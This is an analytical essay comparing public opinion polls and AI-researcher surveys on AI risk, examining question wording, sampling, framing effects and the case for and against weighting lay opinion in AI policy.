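# Comparing public opinion polls with expert surveys on AI risk

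## The surveys and how they ask their questions

Public opinion polls and expert surveys are the two main ways to find out what people think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). For polls, researchers question a cross-section of adults, most of whom have no professional knowledge of AI. For expert surveys, they question people who work on the technology, usually people who have recently published research. Since 2019, writers on AI policy have compared the two kinds of results and drawn conflicting lessons from the differences. Some conclude that the public has concerns of its own and should have a say in decisions about AI, while others conclude that the views of people without expertise deserve less weight. Both conclusions assume that the two groups answered the same question, but the questions often differed.

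Two projects supply much of the data. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute founded at Oxford, polled the American public in 2018 and surveyed AI researchers the following year. Katja Grace of the Berkeley group AI Impacts leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the GovAI poll, also co-wrote the paper on the 2016 ESPAI survey, which is probably why their poll includes a question similar enough to one of ESPAI's to compare.

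### Polling the public

Pollsters can draw conclusions about a country only if the people they question resemble it. A nationally representative sample is one they have chosen or weighted to match the make-up of the country's adult population. Weighting means counting some answers more than others. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but only 40% of the people who answered. The pollster multiplies each woman's answer by 51/40, or about 1.28, and each man's by 49/60, or about 0.82, so that the totals reflect the real balance. This corrects only for traits the pollster can measure. If people who sign up for online surveys like new technology more than other people do, weighting by age and sex will not remove that bias.

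Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an online survey of 2,000 US adults conducted by the firm YouGov in June 2018. YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its opt-in panel and narrowed them to 2,000 by matching on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers by region, 2016 presidential vote and other factors. Zhang and Dafoe publicly registered their planned analysis beforehand, which guards against searching the data for a striking result, but they still called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

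Respondents first read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and diagnosing disease. They were then asked for their opinion: 41% supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% did not know. Someone who has just read about diagnosing disease may well answer more favorably than someone who has read no examples, so the 41% reflects support for AI as Zhang and Dafoe described it.

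They also borrowed a question from a 2017 Eurobarometer, a European Union opinion survey, on whether AI and robots "require careful management". Of the Americans, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, close to the EU averages of 88% and 7%. A random third of the sample answered about AI alone and another third about robots alone, and the wording made no measurable difference. The 82% is compatible with the 41%, since a person can want AI and also want someone to manage it. But few people would oppose careful management of anything, and the figure doesn't show which rules respondents would accept.

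Support for AI varied by group. It was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high-school education or less, 58% among people with programming experience and 31% among everyone else, and 47% among men and 35% among women. AI researchers are highly educated, can program and are mostly men, so some of the gap between them and the public may come from these traits rather than from what they know about AI.

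In the chapter *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe describe another exercise, in which each respondent judged five risks from a list of 15, including water crises and terrorism. Harm from AI within ten years came near the bottom for both likelihood and severity. The World Economic Forum had asked nearly 1,000 experts about a similar list, and they also ranked harm from new technologies low. The public's probability estimates are harder to believe than its ranking because, if taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade, each bad enough to hurt a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale, which was labelled 40–60%. If so, the public's ranking of the risks is more informative than its probability estimates.

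### American opinion since 2018

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many polls that followed, concentrating on the United States and Britain. The review, written for GovAI, draws on AI SHARE, a Purdue University database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies dating from 2014 to 2023, of which 189 are polls of the public. According to the review, feeling about AI was mixed and perhaps leaned towards concern. People generally wanted regulation but had only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do it well. They thought AI was more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it, though most people in North America and Europe did not expect it to take their own jobs in the next few years. People who understood more about AI were often more optimistic, and sometimes more worried about particular risks.

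Dreksler and colleagues did not search the literature systematically. They regret the lack of good tracking studies, which ask similar samples the same question year after year. They also warn against generalising from Western polls, because respondents in China and India are often more positive about AI. The 2025 country figures in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) similarly show very high optimism in Indonesia and China.

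Americans now clearly lean towards concern about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, whose members volunteer, a rule that would also have excluded the 2018 GovAI poll. He did so because such panels can give very inaccurate results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its own random panel.

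In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the answer options. Pew included a middle option, which 37% chose; 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. Pew's question gives better evidence of change because Pew had asked it before, though with a slightly different introduction. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. The difference between Pew's 9% and the 41% who supported developing AI in 2018 doesn't show a collapse in support, because the two questions are about different things.

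Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, in which 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. He takes the total, 73%, as the share who believe the risk exists. That seems fair, but their answers don't show how large they think the risk is, since a person can be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

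*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

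### Surveying AI researchers

For ESPAI, Grace's team writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain venues in the previous year, rather than drawing a sample of the field. In 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, which brought the number of invitations to around 20,000. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of both rounds in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 round had 738 participants, a response rate of 17%, and the 2023 round had 2,778, a response rate of 15%.

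A low response rate can bias a survey's results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. One concern is that researchers worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the team paid participants, and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Only about a tenth of participants had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given it little or no thought, the median probability of human extinction or something comparable (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order) was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence that they did not raise the average, which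 a few very high answers can move.

One of ESPAI's questions about risk concerns the outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that does all or almost all tasks better than people. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, HLMI meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe gave the public a less demanding definition, which required machines to be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

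Every ESPAI participant was asked to assume that HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Across all participants, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, down from a mean of 14% in 2022. In 2023, 38% of participants put it at 10% or more.

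Each participant also received one of three more direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Grace and colleagues varied the wording to look for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Of those asked about AI advances in general, 47% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked about human inability to control AI and 41% of those given a limit of a hundred years. With the outcome question included, the range is 38% to 51%. The loss-of-control question drew a higher figure than the general one, even though extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable. The two groups were random subsets of 661 and 1,321 people, and the four-point gap between them could be chance.

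In GovAI's own survey, Dafoe and his co-authors questioned 524 researchers who had published at two top AI conferences. The respondents' median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though two of its rounds drew on the same two conferences.

Participants also worried about harms other than extinction. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority was 70%, up from 49% in 2016.

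Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In the 2025 FAQ, she said the results were coming soon, but none appear to have come out by early December 2026. The published figures are therefore three years old, and researchers may have changed their minds since. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The two surveys' questions differ too much to prove a shift, but the new result is reason enough not to treat the 2023 answers as current.

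### The first direct comparison

Zhang and Dafoe made the first comparison between the GovAI poll and ESPAI in their 2019 report. They asked the public to suppose that HLMI could be developed one day and to say how positive or negative its long-run overall effect on humanity would be. Respondents picked one answer. Of these respondents, 26% expected a good result (5% "extremely good" and 21% "on balance good"), 34% expected harm (22% "on balance bad" and 12% "extremely bad", with possible human extinction), and 18% did not know.

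For the experts, Zhang and Dafoe used ESPAI's 2016 round, in which researchers divided probability among the same outcomes. The mean probability was 27% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad". They concluded that the experts, unlike the public, expected HLMI to do more good than harm. They noted that the formats differed, but the public's 12% and the experts' 9% are easily mistaken for measurements of the same thing when they appear side by side.

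The 12% is the share of people who chose "extremely bad", while the 9% is the average probability that experts gave it. If ten experts each gave "extremely bad" a probability of 9% and then had to choose one outcome, as the public did, none of them would choose it, assuming each chose the outcome they thought likeliest. The remaining 91% would be split among four outcomes, so at least one of those must be more probable. If one expert instead gave "extremely bad" 90% and the other nine gave it zero, the average would still be 9%, but one expert in ten would choose it.

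The true range is wider still, because one of five outcomes can be the likeliest with a probability barely above 20%. Nearly 45% of a group could therefore regard "extremely bad" as the likeliest outcome while the group's mean stayed at 9%, if everyone else gave it zero. The public's 12% is just as hard to convert into a mean probability. A respondent who picked "on balance bad" may have thought the chance of extinction was 30%, but the poll gave them no way to report that. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two numbers which group was more worried about extinction.

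*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for ESPAI's 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. The answers are so skewed that someone who quotes the mean as the typical researcher's view gives a figure more than three times the median.

ESPAI also reports a share of people, as the poll does. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad. Among members of the public who took a side in 2018, 43% expected good and 57% expected harm (a ratio of 26 to 34). The surveys were five years apart, and the public was judging a less demanding version of HLMI, which it also expected to arrive much sooner than researchers did. Even so, the gap between 68% and 43% is hard to attribute to the format of the question, and researchers do seem to have been more hopeful that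 HLMI would turn out well.

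## The case for giving the public a say

The case for involving the public in AI policy rests on the moral premise that people should have some influence over decisions whose consequences they bear. This holds even if they know less about AI than researchers do and are badly wrong about when it will reach some milestone. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, calls the public "a major stakeholder in shaping the future of AI" and concludes that discussions about governing the technology should include it. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, point out that members of the public will use AI, live with its effects and vote for the politicians who govern it.

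Experts seem to accept the factual part of this argument, that the public bears the consequences. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 risks over three rounds of a Delphi study, a method in which panellists usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It is less clear how much influence the public should have as a result. Surgeons need patients' consent because patients bear the consequences of surgery, but patients don't choose the surgical technique.

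Zhang also argues that polls can bring out "concerns that are not salient in elite discourses". The chapter's material on facial recognition illustrates this. Much of the criticism of the technology had been about police use, yet 59% of American adults accepted the police using it to assess threats in public spaces, while only 15% accepted advertisers using it to track responses to their ads. In Britain, 70% supported using it in criminal investigations, 7% supported supermarkets using it to follow shoppers' behaviour, and 4% supported employers using it to evaluate job candidates. A lawmaker guided only by the polls would start with shops and employers rather than the police, who were the critics' main concern. Technical knowledge of the software doesn't settle which of these priorities is right.

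The same example shows a problem with national polls, which give every respondent the same weight apart from corrections that make the sample representative. Black Americans were much less likely to support police use of facial recognition, and researchers had found that commercial programs were much less accurate for women with darker skin than for white men. If people deserve a say because they bear the consequences, those most likely to suffer from a misidentification have a stronger claim than the 59%.

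A more practical argument is that policies the public rejects may not last. In the Brookings commentary, Dreksler and colleagues call inattention to public opinion "not just a democratic blind spot" but possibly "a strategic error". Zhang gives examples from other technologies. Voters banned nuclear power in Austria in 1978 and in Italy in 2011, and Swiss voters chose to phase it out in 2017. In 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, and officials withdrew the grades.

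These cases show that the public can stop a technology. They are weaker evidence that unpopular rules usually fail, because Zhang picked cases in which people mobilised and did not count the unpopular rules that survived. One of the other precedents is the success of American anti-vaccine groups in pushing states to allow non-medical exemptions, which is a poor argument for public influence. The practical argument gives a government good reason to find out early what people will object to, but not to do what people want, since a company could use the same polls to plan its advertising.

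### Where the two groups agree

If researchers and the public want much the same things, giving the public a say sacrifices little expertise. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by comparing GovAI's 2019 survey of 524 researchers with its 2018 poll of the public. Both groups rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. Data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles were in the top five for both. The researchers' other two were bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems.

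This overlap is easy to overstate, because the machine-learning researchers rated almost every issue at about 2.5, so small differences decided which ones reached the top five. In 2019 the researchers also put significantly less weight than the American public had in 2018 on unemployment caused by technology, on bias in hiring and on value alignment, which the survey defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

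*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a similar result from a larger and more recent survey, which compared AI researchers with the British public. It questioned 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, using some questions from British polls of 2023. Asked to choose AI's possible negative effects from a list, researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth. The response rate was only 7.6%, and the researchers worked in 92 countries, though those based in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest.

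O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from the original creator before training on text or images. Among researchers, 47% of those in academia and 43% of those in industry said yes, compared with 37% of the British public. However, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among members of the public who gave an opinion, 49% said yes, about the same share as among researchers.

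The Pew Research Center made a cleaner comparison in 2024 by putting the same questions to American adults and 1,013 AI experts. The results, published in April 2025, show that 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Asked about government regulation of AI, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that it would not go far enough than that it would go too far. At least on these numbers, a politician who wants stricter rules would not be siding with the public against the experts.

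In 2026, the agreement seems to extend to the speed of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Two months later, Sandle reported that most of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. But that figure combines researchers who would slow development with those who would stop it, and the CBS poll suggests that the distinction matters a good deal to the public.

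In an earlier survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Rejecting the fastest possible pace is a much milder position than favouring a slowdown, so comparing the two surveys can't show how far opinion has moved.

Some of the people building the most advanced systems have also asked for a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. Because they chose to sign, their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agrees, and they asked only for the ability to slow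 down, not for a slowdown. The statement is still striking because many of them have a financial interest in their companies' success. They explained that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and public pressure on governments might help with that problem.

### Trust, interests and values

Consulting the public is safer when the public and researchers agree, but it is also less necessary. If the two groups always wanted the same things, a government could ask only the researchers. The stronger reason to ask the public separately is that they sometimes disagree with researchers about questions that technical knowledge can't resolve.

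AI researchers and the American public differ on which organisations they trust with advanced AI. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate their trust in each to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. The American public, answering a similar question about confidence, gave it 1.56, among the highest ratings for any institution. All the researchers surveyed, including those outside the United States, gave the United Nations 1.74 and the European Union 1.98, and they trusted international organisations more than the public did.

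Expertise in machine learning does not make someone an expert on armies. The researchers' distrust may partly reflect moral objections, since 58% of them strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. It may also reflect nationality, because Zhang and colleagues classified researchers by where they worked, and some had come from abroad. Neither explanation makes the researchers' distrust unreasonable or gives it more authority than the public's trust.

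Background clearly mattered on another issue, the importance of reducing risks from US-China competition over AI. The public rated it 2.52 out of 3 and the researchers 1.77. Researchers with a first degree from China rated it 2.26, those with one from the United States 1.90, and those with one from Europe 1.59. Despite their similar technical training, these groups differed from one another almost as much as researchers overall differed from the public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording may have lowered the researchers' score, because some may have thought the risks were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help.

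Differences in wording can make that result hard to compare with newer polls. The 2018 question was about reducing the risks of competition, whereas Ortutay and Sanders report on a 2026 question in which slightly fewer than half of American adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China on AI. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern has fallen steeply since 2018, because someone alarmed by an AI race could consistently give a high answer to the first question and a low answer to the second.

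The two groups differ even more in their interests than in their trust. In Pew's surveys, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since AI researchers have skills that AI companies pay for, while many other workers could lose their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most about job losses and can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. A government that consulted only experts would hear mostly from people who expect to gain from AI.

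British figures on the balance of AI's risks and benefits fit the same pattern. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or equalled the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public saw no positive impact. Interests can't explain the whole gap, because researchers also know of more uses for AI. Someone who has never heard of a helpful medical application can't count it as a benefit.

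A case where experts and the public expect roughly the same future but prefer different policies would help separate values from knowledge. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) come close to providing one in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such a system would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%, and the two groups' overall forecasts of when it would happen did not differ significantly.

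The public and researchers differed a great deal on policy. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, while researchers split almost evenly, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. The share who thought developers should never choose to build them was 41% among the public and 17% among researchers. Each respondent saw only half of the policy statements, so the percentages come from about 410 members of the public and 290 researchers. Even so, the 25-point gap on regulation is far too large to be due to chance.

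Beliefs about danger explain this gap better than forecasts do. 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers. But the public also gave a higher chance that AI would never have subjective experience (a median of 25%, against 10% for researchers), which ought to make regulation seem less urgent. The rest of the gap could come from a greater dislike of risk, from having less to lose if regulation slows research, or from moral unease about creating something that can suffer. None of these reflects a misunderstanding of machine learning.

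### From opinions to rules

Even if the public's preferences deserve weight, a poll may not reveal what rule people would choose. Respondents answer in seconds, often on a subject they have never had to think about, and "regulation" can mean anything from a label on a chatbot to a ban. In the subjective-experience survey, for example, 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. But when asked whether governments should ban such systems, 31% were in favour and 41% were against.

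Polls about who should regulate AI are also hard to turn into policy. Dreksler and colleagues, in the Brookings commentary, cite a 2023 survey in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry. In Britain, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Yet in a global survey from 2022, 67% wanted governments and existing regulators to regulate AI, 67% wanted an independent AI regulator, 64% wanted industry to do it, and 70% wanted them to do it together. Because a majority supported each option, a legislator can't use the poll to choose between them.

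Trust scores are an unreliable guide to which policies the public supports. The American public trusted its military far more than researchers did, yet in a 2023 poll that presented American voters with arguments for both national and international regulation, 60% supported international regulation of AI in military applications such as nuclear weapons.

Pollsters can reduce the vagueness by asking about a specific bill. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independent and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans supported an AI bill from two progressive lawmakers. Such a result is more useful to a legislator than general enthusiasm for regulation, and the Republican support is hard to attribute to party loyalty. But most voters have not read the bills they are polled on, so their answers depend heavily on how the pollster summarizes the bill and whether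 the summary mentions any costs.

Polls are better at ranking aims. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, Americans gave protecting workers about the same priority as keeping AI under human control, while only about half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. A regulator can't use those answers to decide which tests a model should pass before release, but they do suggest which way the public would lean if a test delayed a product. The most defensible version of the democratic argument is that the public should have influence over aims and acceptable risks, with much of the design left to specialists.

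Supporters of deliberative methods think the public can do more than that, given time and information. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a roughly representative group, provide balanced briefing material, let participants discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and compare their opinions before and after. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI chatbots for Meta in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants concluded that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and could behave in human-like ways, provided users know about it. A poll question about support for regulation could not have produced that condition.

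Deliberation has its own weaknesses. The sponsor usually chooses the subject, and Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, a narrower question than whether companies should build more powerful AI. Participants also stop being typical of the public once they have spent hours with experts. This may improve their conclusions, but voters who did not take part have no particular reason to accept them, so deliberation does more to improve the advice than to secure public trust.

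O'Donovan and colleagues want more dialogue between researchers and the public, and they object to surveys such as ESPAI that treat researchers mainly as forecasters. Researchers and the public answer on more equal terms when a survey asks what worries them instead of how probable some event is. But few researchers seem troubled by the public's lack of involvement. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, about four of the 3,718 who answered (0.1%) mentioned the lack of public involvement in governing it, while about 200 mentioned the public's failure to understand it.

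## The case for discounting lay opinion

People who would give lay opinion less weight can still accept that the public should choose the aims of AI policy. They argue that people who study the technology are more likely to be right about factual questions, such as whether machines will outperform people at almost every task by 2040. On this view, when the two groups disagree about such a question, the public is probably wrong, and the size of the gap is a rough measure of how wrong. A government that follows public opinion on the question then builds the error into its policy.

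### Experts as a yardstick

The economist Bryan Caplan developed this reasoning into a method, which he summarised in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay based on his book of the same name. Official figures can show whether some public beliefs are true. In one American survey, 41% of people wrongly thought foreign aid was one of the two biggest items in the federal budget, while only 14% correctly named Social Security. Official figures can't settle questions such as the economic effects of immigration, so for these Caplan uses expert opinion as the standard. He grants that experts have been wrong before, but he presumes that when they disagree with laymen, the experts are probably right.

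One objection is that experts have biases of their own. Caplan tested for these using a survey that put the same questions to economists and the public. In it, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Critics attribute such gaps to economists' comfortable incomes, secure jobs or right-wing politics. When Caplan adjusted for income, job security, gender and race, the overall gap between the two groups shrank only mildly. When he adjusted for party and ideology, it grew a little, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. He concludes that most of the gap comes from what economists know.

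Caplan also argues that the public's mistakes don't cancel out, because most people err in the same direction. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter's false belief about policy does that voter no harm, and people can keep whichever beliefs feel best. He calls this rational irrationality. His remedies include leaving more decisions to markets and having experts tell the public bluntly where it is wrong.

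Most comparisons of AI researchers with the public leave out Caplan's adjustments. Experts are far more likely than the public to expect to benefit personally from AI, so the unadjusted gap between the two groups' views reflects self-interest as well as knowledge.

Few writers seem to have made the whole argument about AI under their own names, but some come close. Cato Institute's *The AI Future* describes a consensus among lab experts, startup founders and researchers that AI has become more sophisticated, and adds: "The same is not true of popular discourse around AI". Most of these experts work for companies that sell AI or hope to, and Caplan would adjust for that kind of bias. Sha Sajadieh and a co-author, in The Washington Post's *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (2026), contrasted the 84% of respondents in China who were excited about AI with the 38% in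 the United States. But most Chinese respondents are laymen too, and if caricatures can make Americans too gloomy about AI, they can also make other publics too cheerful.

Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that understanding public opinion was essential to "crafting informed policy and identifying opportunities to educate the public". These two aims conflict when people worry about something that experts don't, because an official then has to decide whether to act on the worry or try to correct it.

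### What the public knows about AI

There is some evidence that the public knows little about AI. In the 2018 poll, Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) without defining it, and asked which of ten applications used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Of the people asked about AI, 63% ticked virtual assistants and 56% ticked driverless cars, but fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon.

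However, an unticked box is weak evidence of a false belief. Only 68% of the people asked about robotics ticked industrial robots, and respondents who spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes empty. Zhang and Dafoe also mention the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. Because of this effect, someone who doesn't call Google Translate AI may still understand it well.

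Zhang adds that the public tends to think of AI in human terms. In a 2018 British survey that asked people to describe AI, 42% mentioned computers doing what human minds do, and 25% mentioned robots. Zhang suspects that news coverage and films are responsible for this tendency. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly preferred definitions based on mathematical problem-solving and technical function. But most English-language policy documents on AI also defined it by comparison with human thought or behaviour, and the expert surveys define HLMI by comparison with humans too.

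Misunderstanding can also make people too trusting. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that few people realise chatbots generate their answers from statistical patterns, and that some still believe chatbots look facts up in a database. Users who believe this may trust a confidently stated mistake. So even from clear proof of public ignorance, a regulator could not tell whether the public was too worried about AI or not worried enough.

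### Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence

Forecasts are a better test because they will turn out right or wrong. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked the public how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They pooled the answers using the method Grace's team had applied to researchers in 2016, and got a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert gave 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039. Both lay groups gave earlier dates than the experts, which is the one-sided pattern Caplan describes.

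But the public was judging an easier milestone, defined by the performance of the median human rather than the best. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap, because they thought 35 years was too large a difference for the definitions to account for. They had also found similarly early forecasts in a July 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay: a median probability of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

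Both reasons are weaker than they look. Zhang and Dafoe present the pilot as a test of the researchers' definition, but the wording they print describes systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is much closer to the easier milestone. The pilot therefore shows that people give similar forecasts for two fairly undemanding definitions, but not what they would have forecast under the researchers' definition.

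Question wording moves researchers' own forecasts by more than the 35 years that separate them from the public's. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates can't both be sound. If a 35-year gap shows that the public is wrong, this 69-year gap shows that researchers' forecasts are an unreliable standard, at least for dates. Even with the definition held fixed, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance was 17 years away in one answer format and 34 in another. The 2047 date is also 14 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2016.

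Another way to test whether knowledge explains the gap is to compare better- and worse-informed members of the public, which Caplan mentions as an alternative to using experts. Zhang and Dafoe's sample included 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering. Their median probability for HLMI by 2028 was 50%, compared with 54% for the whole sample, and for 2038 both medians were 70%. Only the 50-year forecasts differed much, with medians of 73% for the degree holders and 88% for the whole sample. If ignorance of computing had produced the early dates, the degree holders' forecasts should have been much closer to the researchers'. The test is crude because an engineering degree may involve no AI.

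The difference between 50% and 54% may not be real. Zhang and Dafoe generally replaced "don't know" answers with the sample mean when calculating their summary figures, and the mean for 2028 was also 54%. Every other median and quartile they give for the whole sample is 30%, 50%, 70%, 88% or 97%, as one would expect if respondents chose from a short list of ranges. The median of 54% therefore probably comes from someone who answered "don't know".

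### Very small probabilities

Evidence against lay forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI invited specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and surveyed the public for comparison. FRI's Ezra Karger explained the design of the public survey in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

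The team recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. The team then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X". The median for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

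A number that unstable cannot be the basis for policy. The cause of the drop is less clear, because the team changed two things at once. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader argued that percentages lead people to choose numbers between 1 and 99, while another thought the list of tiny probabilities had the bigger effect. A follow-up partly supports the second reader. When Karger's team removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

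Karger suggests that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. The second explanation seems likely for many of them. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, but has never put a number on it, might write 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another without changing their mind. If so, the public's belief is vague but stable, and most of the precision in the answers came from the questionnaire.

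At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not repeated the test with specialists or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in those groups, because most specialists had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. A thousandfold drop would lower the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 3% to 0.003%. Karger also recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then putting the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

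Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people in general usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it.

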